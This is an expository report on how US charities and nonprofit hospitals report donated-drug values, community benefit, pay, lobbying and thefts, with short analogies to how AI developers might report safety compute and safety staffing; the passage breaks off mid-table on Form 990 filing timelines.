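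Becerra answered that a charity could not use the prices of a market it was not allowed to enter. Much of the disagreement is about whom the ban binds. Under US accounting rules, it binds only the charity that first receives the drugs, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Urges the Financial Accounting Standards Board* (2020). A hypothetical buyer could then resell the drugs in the United States, and so would pay close to the US price. In California, however, the ban also binds any nonprofit that later uses the drugs, and a buyer who could use them only abroad would pay much less.

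The overseas price is usually the better guide for a donor who wants to know how much help a charity gave, because it is roughly what the charity would have paid for the same medicine. Mims, a former chair of an advisory committee to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, thought the right value might lie somewhere in between. He noted that the standards also allow for an asset's future benefit, so "a nickel might not be right".

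Becerra tried to settle the matter with a 2019 bill, AB 1181, which would have made charities value restricted drugs at prices in the end recipient's market. InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations, objected that charities would need one set of accounts for California and another for everyone else. It argued that this would raise their overhead, make their results harder to compare and push some small charities out of certain kinds of work. It also pointed out that its members had adopted a common method in 2018 for valuing donated drugs.

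The objection about comparability is serious because donors in different states would have seen different figures for the same charity. The objection about cost is weaker because the California Legislature's *CA AB1181* allowed a reasonable estimate when a charity could not find the local price. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that overvaluation was a problem but thought the requirement was too burdensome, and noted that no other state had one like it.

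### How the cases ended

The charities first appealed to an administrative law judge, who found that Food for the Poor and CMMB had valued their drugs within the accounting rules but had deceived donors. Food for the Poor had spent less than 70% of its cash donations on programs, and CMMB less than 80%. The judge upheld the penalties and ordered both charities to stop quoting Californian donors a ratio that combined cash and goods, but refused to revoke Food for the Poor's registration. The attorney general adopted these decisions in full, including the finding against him on valuation. The order against MAP International also survived its appeal, according to Fuchs and colleagues.

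Food for the Poor and CMMB then went to court, arguing that the state's law violated their right to free speech. In 2021 a Los Angeles trial judge agreed and cancelled their penalties. According to the California Court of Appeal, the judge had decided that the evidence supported the finding of deception, and cancelled the penalties only because the law behind them was unconstitutional. CMMB (2021), however, announced that the court had found its solicitations "truthful".

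The attorney general did not appeal against the free-speech rulings, but he challenged two permanent injunctions that stopped him from enforcing the provisions, and the appeal court lifted them in March 2025. The charities had not requested injunctions in their original complaints or proved that they needed them, so the court sent the question back to the trial judge. It also approved a narrower version of the law that lets the attorney general issue cease-and-desist orders over false or missing reports but not over deceptive fundraising appeals.

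The charities therefore won on valuation, but the attorney general was right that they had misled donors. The two charities that went to court still escaped the penalties. An auditor could properly approve a charity's accounts even if a donor drew a false conclusion from the percentage in the letter.

### What the new accounting rule changed

In September 2020 FASB issued ASU 2020-07, a rule on gifts in kind that applies to fiscal years beginning after 15 June 2021. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Guidance on Not-for-Profit Entities’ Presentation* sets out the rule's requirements. Charities must show donated goods and services on a separate line from cash and break them down by type. For each type, a charity must explain whether it sold or used the goods, which programs they went to, what restrictions the donor imposed and how it valued the goods. If it used prices from a market where the donor had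 barred it from selling or using the goods, it must identify that market.

The rule did not change how charities value donated drugs. FASB's fair-value requirements cover many kinds of transactions by all kinds of organisations, and KPMG reports that the board feared unintended consequences if it altered them. The standard includes an example in which an imaginary charity receives drugs that can only be used abroad and values some of them at US wholesale prices. FASB adds that the example is not guidance on valuation, but it will still reassure charities that want to use US prices. Becerra had objected that the draft would let charities go on overvaluing their drugs.

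Readers of the notes to a charity's accounts can now learn that it used US prices for drugs it could not distribute in the US. But the rule does not require the charity to report quantities or an overseas price, so readers cannot recalculate the value.

### Dollars and truckloads

Counting goods instead of pricing them avoids part of the problem. Food for the Poor's *Financial Information* gives its yearly aid in dollars and in tractor-trailer loads. In 2021 the charity distributed $790.4 million of aid in 3,402 trailers, and in 2022 it distributed $386 million in 2,691. The dollar value fell 51%, but the number of trailers fell only 21%. The totals do not show whether the charity shipped cheaper goods or put lower prices on similar ones.

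Over the same year, the charity's fundraising rose from 4.9% to 9.2% of its expenses, and the charity attributed the increase to tougher competition for donors. But if the value of its aid was close to its program spending, it spent about $40 million on fundraising in both years, and the percentage rose mainly because the value of the aid had fallen.

Trailer counts are crude, since a load of rice counts the same as a load of heart medicine. But a charity cannot increase the count by choosing another country's prices, and a shipping company's records could confirm the count.

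AI developers face a similar choice when they report compute. A developer might use 100 million chip-hours in a year, 5 million of them for safety research. The list price is $5 per chip-hour, but the developer pays $2 under its contract. A cloud provider might also give it free credits for the safety work, and the developer could count those credits at list price.

| How the developer reports its compute | Safety | Everything else | Safety share |
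|---|---|---|---|
| All at the contract price | $10 million | $190 million | 5% |
| All at list price | $25 million | $475 million | 5% |
| Safety credits at list price, the rest at the contract price | $25 million | $190 million | 11.6% |
| In chip-hours | 5 million | 95 million | 5% |

The developer does the same amount of safety research in every row. A figure in chip-hours doesn't depend on prices, although a new chip can do much more work in an hour than an old one.

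## What nonprofit hospitals count as community benefit

Nonprofit hospitals have less freedom to choose the prices they use in their reports than charities that ship donated medicines, because the IRS makes hospitals report free care at cost instead of list price. Their community benefit totals depend more on which kinds of spending they include.

### Why hospitals have to show a benefit

The tax code does not list hospitals among the organizations that qualify for exemption. The IRS and the courts accept them because promoting a community's health is a charitable purpose, but the IRS has changed what a hospital must do to show that it serves this purpose, according to GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Improve Oversight of Hospitals’ Tax-Exempt Status* (2020). In 1956 the IRS required tax-exempt hospitals to treat people who could not pay, as far as the hospitals' finances allowed. It dropped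 that requirement in 1969, four years after Congress created Medicare (public insurance mainly for older people) and Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes). Since then the IRS has only given examples of what a charitable hospital does, such as running an emergency room open to everyone, accepting Medicare and Medicaid patients, and spending any surplus on better facilities, training or research.

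For-profit hospitals now do many of the same things as nonprofit hospitals. Since 1986, federal law has required every hospital with an emergency room to give emergency treatment to people who cannot pay. GAO concluded that a nonprofit hospital could in theory keep its tax exemption while spending almost nothing on charity.

TIGTA's *Vague and Outdated Guidance Creates Challenges for Tax-Exempt Hospital Oversight* (2025) cites an estimate that the tax exemption was worth $37.4 billion to 2,927 hospitals in 2021, including state and local taxes. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a research group, expects the federal government alone to lose about $260 billion from the exemption between 2025 and 2034.

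After Congress questioned whether hospitals were earning their tax exemption, the IRS created the current Schedule H, which hospitals first had to complete in full for 2009. Hospitals helped write the definitions they use in these reports. According to *The Evolution of Community Benefit*, the IRS took its categories and definitions from a scheme developed by the Catholic Health Association, which represents Catholic hospitals.

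### What goes into the total

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule H (Form 990)* explain what hospitals may count in each category. *Provision of Community Benefits by Tax-Exempt U.S. Hospitals* (Young, Chou and colleagues, 2013) analysed the forms of 1,835 hospitals for fiscal 2009, about two-thirds of all private tax-exempt general hospitals. The last column below gives these hospitals' averages as a share of operating expenses.

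| Category | What a hospital may count | What it must leave out | Average share, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity care | Free or discounted care for patients who meet the hospital's own criteria | Other patients' unpaid bills, known as bad debt | 1.9% |
| Medicaid and similar programs | The cost of care minus what the programs pay | Losses on Medicare patients | 3.4% |
| Subsidised services | Services that lose money but meet a local need, such as addiction treatment | Losses already counted in the two rows above | 1.1% |
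| Community health programs | Work to improve public health, such as vaccination drives | Programs that serve mainly as marketing | 0.4% |
| Training | Courses for doctors and nurses who may then work anywhere | Courses open only to the hospital's own staff | 0.4% |
| Research | Studies with public results, paid for by the hospital, a government or another tax-exempt body | Studies that companies pay for | 0.1% |
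| Gifts to community groups | Cash or goods restricted to one of the purposes above | Payments in place of local taxes | 0.2% |
| **Total** | | | **7.5%** |

More than 85% of community benefit spending was for patient care. The top tenth of hospitals spent an average of 20.1% of their expenses on community benefit, and the bottom tenth spent 1.1%. Neither local incomes nor the share of residents without insurance explained the difference. Hospitals spent more in states with their own broad reporting requirements, but the study covered only one year, so it can't show whether the requirements were the reason.

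The average also depends on what the reader includes. For a hospital with $1 billion of operating expenses and average spending in every category, the total could be any of these:

- **Charity care only:** $19 million.
- **Charity care and losses on Medicaid and similar programs:** $53 million.
- **All seven categories:** $75 million.
- **All seven categories and bad debt:** more than $110 million.

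Hospitals must report bad debt and Medicare losses on Schedule H, but the IRS leaves both out of the community benefit total. The industry's main lobby group, the American Hospital Association (2018), also counted Medicare losses, the bad debt that hospitals attributed to charity care, and community building, which includes work on neighbourhood conditions. On that basis it estimated that hospitals provided $67.4 billion of benefit in 2013.

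### Decisions that hospitals make for themselves

Whether an unpaid bill counts as charity care or bad debt depends partly on the hospital's own policy. If a patient cannot pay a $5,000 bill and qualifies for help under that policy, the hospital can count the cost of the care as community benefit. If the same patient never applies, the bill usually becomes bad debt. Nonprofit hospitals estimated that about $2.7 billion of the bad debt they reported in 2019 came from patients who probably qualified for charity care, according to KFF's *Hospital Charity Care*.

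A hospital can therefore raise its charity care figure by making its criteria more generous, even if it collects at least as much money as before. Patients who newly qualify do benefit, because they no longer owe the debt.

Hospitals also choose how to calculate costs. Suppose a hospital writes off $10 million of charity care at list prices. If its costs are generally 30% of its list prices, it can report $3 million. But if its accounting system tracks the cost of individual treatments, it might find that treating these patients cost $4 million. The IRS tells hospitals to use their most accurate method but lets them decide which one that is.

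The amount a hospital reports also depends on whether a donor restricts a grant to charity care. A hospital that provides $5 million of charity care and receives a $1 million grant restricted to that purpose must subtract the grant and report $4 million. If the grant is unrestricted, the hospital reports the full $5 million, even if it spends the grant on charity care.

Hospitals have less choice in how they report some lines, such as training. Young and colleagues compared hospitals' reported spending on training with the number of trainees they reported in a separate survey, and found a correlation of 0.91. Both numbers came from the hospitals, but trainees are easy to count, so a hospital that exaggerated its spending would risk an obvious mismatch.

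Hospitals complain that the categories are also too narrow. In interviews for *Beyond community benefit*, all but one participant said they did not or could not report all their work on community health. Some of this work was hard to track, and some, such as bringing local groups together to press for new policies, did not fit the form.

### Two reports on the same charity care

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients also file a yearly cost report with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. The report covers charity care too, so outsiders can compare what a hospital told two federal agencies about it.

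*Measuring Nonprofit Hospitals' Provision of Charity Care Using IRS and CMS Data* compared the charity care that hospitals reported to the two agencies for 2011 and 2012. The averages were close, and in 2012 they were 2.54% of revenue in reports to the IRS and 2.36% in reports to CMS. But only 10% of hospitals gave CMS a figure within 20% of the one they gave the IRS, and at 80% of hospitals the two figures differed by about 40% or more. The researchers found few characteristics of hospitals or their markets that could explain the gaps.

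The two agencies define charity care differently, and a Schedule H can cover several hospitals, so a mismatch does not prove that either figure is false. But it makes rankings of individual hospitals doubtful. A national average can be roughly right even when the figures for individual hospitals are far off, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

### The dispute over Medicaid losses

For-profit and government hospitals don't file Schedule H unless they also have charitable status, but they do file Medicare cost reports. *Charity care in government, nonprofit, and for-profit hospitals* (Bai, Zare and colleagues, 2021) compares the three groups using the 2018 cost reports of 4,663 hospitals.

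| Type of hospital | Number | Charity care per $100 of expenses | Share of hospitals giving less than $1 per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 2,709 | $2.30 | 36% |
| For-profit | 930 | $3.80 | 43% |
| Government | 1,024 | $4.10 | 54% |

The last column, from a university press release on Newswise, complicates the result because nonprofits gave the least per dollar of expenses but were also the least likely to give almost nothing. The dollar figures combine all the hospitals in a group, so large hospitals dominate them. The Lown Institute's *Are nonprofit hospitals contributing their fair share of financial assistance?* reports that a 2020 study that averaged across hospitals found no significant difference between nonprofits and for-profits. For-profits spent more on charity care among the largest hospitals, and nonprofits spent more among the smallest.

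Hospital associations object to judging nonprofits by charity care alone. In reply to earlier research based on Medicare cost reports, the American Hospital Association (2020) argued that Medicare and Medicaid cover more than 60% of hospital care but pay less than 89 cents for each dollar that care costs. It put the combined shortfall at $76.6 billion. On this view, a hospital that treats a Medicaid patient at a loss is paying costs that the government should have covered.

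Critics answer that for-profit hospitals bear the same Medicaid losses without a tax exemption. According to a release on Newswise, *Evaluation of Unreimbursed Medicaid Costs Among Nonprofit and For-Profit US Hospitals* found that these losses in 2019 were 2.51% of expenses at nonprofits and 2.53% at for-profits. In half of the 45 states that had both kinds of hospital, the losses were a smaller share of expenses at nonprofits. Bai and Hyman conclude that neither Medicaid losses nor charity care, the two largest parts of community benefit, justify the tax subsidy.

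These losses also depend on a hospital's own costs. Suppose Medicaid pays $8,000 for an operation. A hospital that performs it for $9,000 reports $1,000 of community benefit, while one that spends $12,000 reports $4,000. The second hospital may treat sicker patients or be less efficient.

The critics have strong evidence against the exemption, because if untaxed and taxed hospitals lose the same share on Medicaid, it is hard to see what the public gets in return for the exemption. But this evidence does not show that the losses are imaginary. A hospital in a poor area may lose far more than the average, and an average for all nonprofits can't be used to judge whether that hospital deserves its exemption.

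### The dispute over research

The IRS counts research as a community benefit only if the results are public, so research is more clearly a public good than a loss on a Medicaid patient. But patient advocates and researchers told GAO that a hospital's research might help medicine in general without helping the people who live nearby. Congress seems to expect local benefits, because the Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires each tax-exempt hospital to assess its community's health needs every three years.

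This argument hardly affects the total at most hospitals, because research averages 0.1% of expenses. But it matters a great deal at a few famous hospitals that do a lot of research, including Mayo Clinic, Massachusetts General and Dana-Farber, a cancer centre. The Lown Institute, a health policy think tank, compares each nonprofit hospital's community spending with the value of its tax exemption. In its 2026 report, Mayo Clinic's spending fell $366 million short of its exemption in fiscal 2023, the largest gap in the country, according to *Mayo Clinic lags behind other nonprofit hospitals on charity care, community spending* (MPR News, 2026). *Some Mass. nonprofit hospitals don’t pay their ‘fair share’* (Neisloss, 2026) reports that Massachusetts General had the largest gap in its state and that Dana-Farber also fell short.

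National estimates also differ on whether nonprofit hospitals give more than they receive in tax breaks. The 2026 report covered 3,037 hospitals (Scheetz, 2026, *Half of US nonprofit hospitals get more in tax breaks*) and found that 52% received more than they gave (Gunn, 2026, *Report Finds Nonprofit Hospitals Gain More in Tax Breaks Than They Give*). In 2023 the institute put the share at 77% of 1,773 hospitals, but the fall may reflect the different set of hospitals rather than greater generosity. A study of 2012 data, cited in *Nonprofit Hospital Community Benefit in the U.S*, found that 62% gave more than they received. The studies cover different years, value the exemption differently and count different things as community benefit. At a House hearing, HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, identified this last difference as the reason for conflicting estimates.

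### Who checks the category

The Affordable Care Act requires the IRS to review every tax-exempt hospital's community benefit at least once every three years. GAO found that the IRS had referred almost 1,000 hospitals for audit between 2015 and 2019 but could not say whether it had referred any of them for insufficient community benefit. The IRS had not revoked any hospital's exemption for that reason in ten years.

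GAO found 30 hospital organisations that reported no community benefit spending for 2016, including some that left the section blank. It also gave the IRS a broader list of 37 hospitals that had reported zero or negative spending. The IRS referred 21 of them for further checks, all because of possible problems with their financial assistance policies or their assessments of local needs. It passed the other 16 because they met the requirements in both areas, so in practice it was checking whether hospitals had the right documents rather than how much they gave.

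When an organisation reports one combined figure for several hospitals, the form doesn't show how much community benefit each one provided. In 2016, 46% of hospital facilities belonged to organisations that reported this way. GAO gave the example of an organisation that reports $24 million for its five hospitals, though two of them might have provided $12 million each and the other three nothing.

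Since then, the IRS has cut its review checklist from 207 questions to 17, and TIGTA found that referrals for examination fell by 98% between fiscal 2022 and 2024. Reviewers rely on the hospital's own Schedule H and public sources such as websites, and do not contact the hospital. TIGTA also found that the IRS had missed 142 hospitals it should have included in its three-year review cycle.

### Bills to tighten the rules

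In July 2026 a House committee voted 25 to 15, along party lines, to advance the Tax Exempt Hospital Transparency Act, according to BDO's *Lawmakers Move Forward on Overhaul of Tax Exempt Hospital Reporting Obligations* (2026). The bill would greatly expand what hospitals report, but the accounting firm PwC points out that it would not set a minimum for charity care.

Other bills would set a minimum for community benefit. Congress.wiki's *Holding Nonprofit Hospitals Accountable Act* describes a House bill of April 2025 that would make many nonprofit hospitals spend at least the full value of their tax exemption on listed activities. A Maryland bill, summarised in Legilist's *Nonprofit Hospitals* (2026), would set a required amount and let a state official revoke the exemption of a hospital that failed to provide it.

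An Illinois bill would limit what hospitals can count as community benefit. According to PRIA's *PROP TX-HOSPITALS*, research and training for new doctors could make up no more than 30% of the claimed benefit, and government-sponsored care no more than 50%. Limits like these would mainly affect hospitals that rely heavily on one disputed category. In the 2009 data, losses on Medicaid and similar programs made up about 45% of the average hospital's total, and training and research together made up about 7%.

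A minimum would be easier to enforce than the current list of examples. But TIGTA cites a warning that hospitals might then focus on activities that count toward it instead of those their communities need most.

### When a reward depends on the label

A minimum would also give hospitals more reason to stretch each category. Suppose a hospital's exemption is worth $50 million and it reports $45 million of community benefit. It could provide another $5 million of charity care. Or it could take a clinic that already loses $5 million a year, argue that the area would be short of care without it, and report it as a subsidised service. Either way it reaches $50 million, but in the second case nobody receives any extra care. The hospital could also lobby for a wider definition, as the industry already does over bad debt and Medicare losses.

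Federal law sets no minimum today, so hospitals have less reason to do this, and there is little direct evidence that they do. A tax incentive in China provides a better test. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a program that cut a firm's tax rate from 25% to 15% if it spent enough on research. From 2008 the threshold was 3%, 4% or 6% of sales, depending on the firm's size.

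If the threshold is 4% of sales, a firm with sales of 100 million yuan and profits of 10 million would pay 2.5 million in tax if it reported 3.5 million of research, and about 1 million less if it reported 4 million. It could make up the difference by doing more research or by relabeling half a million yuan of other costs as research.

Tax records suggested that firms did both. Many reported research spending just above the threshold, and their other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same point. Chinese firms recorded research as part of administrative expenses, so they could relabel a manager's salary as research without changing the total. The researchers estimated that about 24% of the reported research was relabelled. That estimate depends on their model of how firms make decisions, but the drop in other administrative expenses is hard to explain without relabelling.

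An AI developer could define safety spending just as loosely. Suppose it spends 2% of its budget on alignment research, which tries to make models act as people intend, 3% on filters that block harmful content, 4% on security against theft, and 6% on making its products more reliable. It could report that it spends 2% or 15% of its budget on safety, depending on what it counts. Even agreed definitions of capabilities work would leave some cases unclear. If it reported each kind of work on its own line, readers could decide which lines to count, as they can with Schedule H. They could also check whether a rise in one line was matched by a fall in the one beside it, which is the pattern that exposed the Chinese firms.

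## Pay, lobbying and missing money: figures that can be checked elsewhere

Charities report pay and lobbying on Form 990, and independent records exist for both. If such records discourage misreporting, these figures should be more accurate than those in the expense grid. That seems true of pay but not of lobbying, where for years nobody compared the Form 990 figures with the independent records.

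### Pay and headcount

A US employer gives every employee a Form W-2 stating their wages for the calendar year, and sends a copy to the government. Under IRS instructions, charities copy the main figure in their pay list from that form, or from Form 1099 for a director paid as a contractor. A charity that understated its chief executive's salary would therefore contradict a document that the executive needs for a personal tax return. These forms are available to the IRS but not to the public.

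The pay list leaves out a lot. A charity names only its five highest-paid contractors, and only those paid more than $100,000, so it could pay ten consultants $90,000 each without naming any of them. It reports pay from related organisations in a separate column, and can usually omit amounts below $10,000 from any one organisation.

Deferred pay is harder to follow. A W-2 generally excludes money that an executive has been promised but cannot yet collect, so the charity estimates it in another column of its return. If a charity promises its director $100,000 in deferred pay each year for three years and then pays out the $300,000, a reader who adds up the returns will count the money twice.

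The periods also differ, because the pay list covers a calendar year and the expense grid covers the charity's fiscal year, as the accounting firm Wegner CPAs explains in *IRS Form 990 and Financial Statements*. If a charity's fiscal year ends in June 2025 and its director's salary rises from $200,000 to $260,000 in January 2025, the pay list shows $200,000 and the expense grid includes $230,000, and both figures are correct.

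A charity also copies its number of employees from a payroll form, the one it sends to the government with its W-2s. The count includes everyone who worked there at any time in the calendar year, so a charity with 100 jobs that replaced 30 people would report 130 employees. The count excludes contractors and staff whom another company employs on the charity's behalf.

Even so, the pay list can be informative. It showed the public what OpenAI paid its leading researchers when they worked for a charity. It also exposed a theft at the Somerville Homeless Coalition in Massachusetts. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, a board member reading the Form 990 noticed that the chief operating officer had apparently earned $12,000 more than the chief executive. The operating officer, who managed the charity's finances, had been taking an average of $6,000 a month for 18 months. The board member spotted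 the discrepancy without a second document because he knew the chief executive was supposed to earn more.

Publishing pay can also change it. California required cities to post salaries online in 2010, and *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (Mas, 2017) compared cities that had to start doing so with cities that already did. In the cities that had to start, top managers' pay fell by about 7% and their quit rate rose by 75%. The cuts were no larger where pay had been out of line with the job, so Mas attributed them to public dislike of high salaries rather than to better oversight. Charities have published executive pay for decades, so any similar effect on them has probably already happened.

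### Lobbying reports to two governments

Charities have a reason to report as little lobbying as possible. A charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a "substantial part" of its activities, and the law sets no figure for that. A charity can instead choose a fixed limit on its lobbying spending. If it spends $500,000 or less on its mission, it may use up to 20% of that for lobbying. The percentage falls for larger charities, and the limit never exceeds $1 million.

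North Carolina sets no limit, but organisations must register their lobbyists there every year and report their spending every quarter. Prentice (2018), in *Misreporting Nonprofit Lobbying Engagement and Expenses*, compared these reports with the fiscal 2011 Forms 990 of all 143 charities that were incorporated in the state and had registered to lobby there. Prentice entered data by hand from more than 2,100 scanned state filings and matched the quarters to each charity's fiscal year.

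The federal figures should have been at least as high as the state ones, because Form 990 covers lobbying everywhere and the state reports cover only North Carolina. The state also exempts appeals to an organisation's own members and appeals to the wider public that cost less than $3,000 a quarter.

| What the charities reported | Charities | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Some lobbying spending to the state | 132 | 92% |
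| More spending to the state than to the IRS | 63 | 44% |
| Spending to the state but no lobbying to the IRS | 38 | 27% |

The 63 charities in the middle row reported $1.37 million more in lobbying spending to the state than to the IRS. That difference is about 40% of what the whole sample reported to the state.

The true share of charities that underreported could be higher than 44%, because a charity that also lobbied outside North Carolina could leave much of its spending off its IRS return and still report more to the IRS than to the state. The share could also be lower, because North Carolina's law also covers attempts to influence executive officials, for example over an agency's rules, while the IRS counts only attempts to influence legislation. Some charities that reported no lobbying to the IRS may have approached only agencies, though Prentice considers the state and federal definitions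 similar.

Prentice does not claim to know whether the charities meant to mislead. Most had little need to, since half of those that reported lobbying spending to the state spent $15,375 or less, while a charity with a $500,000 budget could have spent $100,000. As with telemarketing fees, the mismatches were more common at small charities and those without an audit. They were less common where a finance chief or treasurer had signed the return.

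Charities that relied on outside lobbyists were more likely to underreport. Of the 72 that told the state they had paid outside lobbyists, 28 reported no such payments on Form 990, although those 28 had paid a total of $968,235. A bookkeeper might simply have recorded the bills as consulting fees.

The state's figures were on a public website, but Prentice knew of no earlier attempt to check Form 990 against them. A charity could therefore report contradictory figures to the state and the IRS without anyone noticing. The IRS's computers catch such contradictions in wages, but to check lobbying, one researcher had to type up thousands of pages. If state filings included each charity's federal tax number and were available as data instead of scans, a computer could do most of the checking.

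### Form 990 and the audited accounts

A charity's Form 990 can be checked against its audited financial statements for the same year. Froelich, Knoepfle and Pollak made this comparison in a study published in 2000. The two documents agreed fairly well on basic totals, such as assets, revenue and spending, many of which an auditor can confirm with outsiders. They agreed less well on how charities divided their expenses by function. Prentice quotes the study's explanations for the errors: unclear instructions, outside accountants who knew little about the charity, and staff who knew too little accounting.

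Wing and colleagues found errors even where the rules were clear. The instructions listed accounting fees as a management cost, but more than a quarter of nonprofits put some or all of these fees in another column. Only 25% of those that received foundation grants correctly counted the cost of writing the proposals as fundraising. About 13% of nonprofits reported no management costs.

Reported revenue could also mislead. On the form used at the time, most charities in the case studies reported all donations on one line, but some left out gifts that donors had restricted to a purpose. Suppose a charity raises $1 million, of which $600,000 is restricted, and spends $100,000 on fundraising. Its fundraising cost is 10% of reported donations if it includes the restricted gifts and 25% if it leaves them out.

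Many large charities consist of several legal entities, including five of the six in the study with revenue above $1.5 million. In three of the five largest cases, one entity reported almost all the management and fundraising costs, which made the others look extraordinarily efficient. The audited statements avoid this problem by combining the figures for the whole group.

The two documents both draw on the charity's own books, so they can agree and still share a mistake. A telemarketer's report or a state lobbying record is a better check because it draws on someone else's books or serves a different purpose.

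An early article in Nonprofit Quarterly said that errors on Form 990 were falling because free online access made charities more careful. That is plausible for blank lines and arithmetic errors, which any reader can spot, but wider access would do less to correct a salary entered in the wrong column.

### A yes-or-no question about theft

When the IRS redesigned Form 990 in 2008, it added a question about "significant diversion" of assets, meaning theft or other unauthorised use. A charity must answer yes if, during the year, it learned of a diversion larger than $250,000, 5% of its gross receipts or 5% of its assets, whichever is lowest. It must then describe what happened, how much it lost and what it did about it.

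The threshold excludes many thefts. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that a typical reported fraud costs a nonprofit about $76,000. A charity with more than about $1.5 million in both receipts and assets would not have to report a loss of that size. Fortune also reports that nobody has clear data on how common nonprofit fraud is.

In 2013 the Washington Post searched returns filed from 2008 to 2012 and found more than 1,000 nonprofits that had answered yes to the question about missing money. Its article, reprinted in Hot Air's *Inside the hidden world of thefts and scams at America's nonprofits* (2013), reported that ten of the largest cases may have involved combined losses of more than half a billion dollars. The reporter Joe Stephens told PBS NewsHour that the largest loss was up to $106 million, which Yeshiva University and its affiliates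 lost in Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. He said many groups gave no amount, and some gave no explanation.

The American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity, reported a loss "in excess of $250,000", but the Post put it at $3.4 million (McCambridge, 2013). The foundation also waited almost three years after the first warning signs to tell the authorities. It said it had left out the full amount because the Justice Department was still investigating (Bond Case Briefs, 2013). That may be a fair reason for delay, but anyone reading the form would have thought the loss was much smaller.

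#### What the answers show about governance

Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, used the Post's database to study which charities reported diversions. They read the explanations and found 53 charities that had reported a diversion by mistake, usually because they had sold property or given it to another charity. Of the remaining 764 cases, only 319 included an estimate of the loss, and the average estimate was $1.5 million. In 38% of the cases, the charity did not identify who was responsible.

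The researchers paired each case with a charity of similar size, in the same field and year, that had reported no diversion. Of the charities with diversions, 52% had an audit, compared with 67% of the others. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found fewer diversions at charities that:

- had an audit, or whose boards reviewed the Form 990 before filing;
- had a conflict-of-interest policy;
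- managed themselves instead of hiring an outside manager;
- had public debt, government grants or restricted donations, and so had outsiders monitoring them.

Whistleblower policies and independent board members made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for everything else.

Harris and colleagues report that public debt and government grants were each associated with a 38% lower likelihood of a diversion, and audits with a likelihood about 35% lower. Those percentages appear to be the raw coefficients of their statistical model. Converted into odds, the reductions are about 31% and 30%, which are still substantial.

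The result for government grants is fragile. Among charities with diversions, 46% had such grants, compared with 33% of charities without diversions. The relationship reversed only when the researchers adjusted for complexity, which they measured by counting a charity's sources of revenue, including government grants. The result for audits is more convincing because its direction is the same with and without the adjustments.

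None of this proves that audits prevent theft, since a careful charity may both hire an auditor and lock up its chequebook. The data may also understate the benefit of good governance, because a well-run charity is more likely to discover a theft and report it. A charity that reports no theft may have had none, failed to notice one, or kept quiet.

#### Why charities keep quiet

Press reports offer an independent record of some thefts. In *Fraud and Corruption in U.S. Nonprofit Entities*, Archambeault, Webber and Greenlee (2015) found that many charities whose frauds had reached the news had not reported them on Form 990. Harris and colleagues put the rate of non-reporting in that research at 10%. Charities probably report a smaller share of the thefts that journalists never hear about, since those are easier to conceal.

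Some charities don't disclose diversions of assets because they don't know what counts as one. *An Investigation of Nonprofit Reporting of Significant Diversions of Assets* (Scheetz, Wilson and Dowis, 2021) found in an experiment that people were more likely to disclose a diversion if they had read the form's instructions, which contain the definition. The IRS could make disclosure more likely by printing the definition beside the question.

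Charities also have a financial reason to say little. *Spreading the News* found that donations fell after a charity disclosed a diversion, and fell further if the press covered it. Donations also fell more when the disclosure was vague or the loss was larger, but only when there was press coverage. They fell less when a charity reported that it had recovered more of the money or improved its governance. A charity that expects no press coverage therefore loses little by being vague.

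The US Treasury announced in April 2026 that it would revise Form 990 to better detect fraud and misuse, according to BDO's *Scrutiny of Nonprofit Sector to Be Enhanced Through Revisions to Form 990*. One proposal is to require clearer reporting of government grants and contracts. Government agencies have their own records of what they pay, so the IRS could check the amounts charities report receiving. It would be harder to check how charities spent the money.

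### Counting safety staff at AI developers

Payroll records could confirm how many people an AI developer employs, but not how many of them work on safety. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, of whom 60 work full time on safety research, 100 spend a quarter of their time testing models for dangerous behaviour, and 80 make products more reliable.

| Whom the developer counts | Safety staff | Share of employees |
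|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety researchers | 60 | 3% |
| Researchers, plus testers in proportion to their time | 85 | 4.3% |
| Researchers, plus every tester as a whole person | 160 | 8% |
| All of these, plus the reliability team under the new name "safety engineering" | 240 | 12% |

The developer's payroll filings would be the same in every row. To report the second row accurately, the developer would have to track how the testers spent their time, which most charities do not do for their own staff.

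Contractors complicate the count further. A developer might hire another company to search its models for flaws, and the people who do it would be on that company's payroll. Invoices would confirm what the developer paid, but not necessarily how many people did the work.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, do not appear on a payroll. A team of 20 people directing thousands of agents might do more safety research than 100 people without them. A developer could then cut its safety staff while doing more safety work, or keep the same staff while assigning nearly all its agents to capabilities work. Developers would therefore have to report the compute their agents used alongside headcount.

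An auditor with access to personnel files could still catch some relabelling. If safety staff rose from 160 to 240 in a year, the auditor could check how many of the additional 80 were new hires or had changed jobs, and how many had kept the same manager and work.

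## How long charity filings take to reach the public

An accurate figure is little use to a donor who sees it after giving. A US charity has up to ten and a half months after its year ends to file Form 990, and the IRS then takes time to release the return. By the time the public can read it, some of the spending it covers may be two years old.

### One dollar spent in January 2025

Suppose a charity that uses the calendar year spends a dollar on 15 January 2025. The dollar counts toward its 2025 total, which it cannot report until the year is over. The return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the year ends, here 15 May 2026, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*, and a charity that asks for six more months gets them automatically. The extended deadline, 15 November 2026, is a Sunday. A return due on a Sunday is on time if it arrives the next business day,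 according to the IRS's *Exempt Organization Return Due Dates*, so the charity has until Monday 16 November.

The IRS then publishes the return as data, and other websites copy it. One of the largest, the newsroom ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer* (Suozzo, Glassford and colleagues, 2013), held 18.2 million filings on 23 November 2026. By then it included the 2025 return that a small charity in Washington state had filed on 22 September (Suozzo and colleagues, *American Studio*).

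| Date | Step | Age of the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | The charity's year ends | 11 months |
| 15 May 2026 | The return is due | 16 months |
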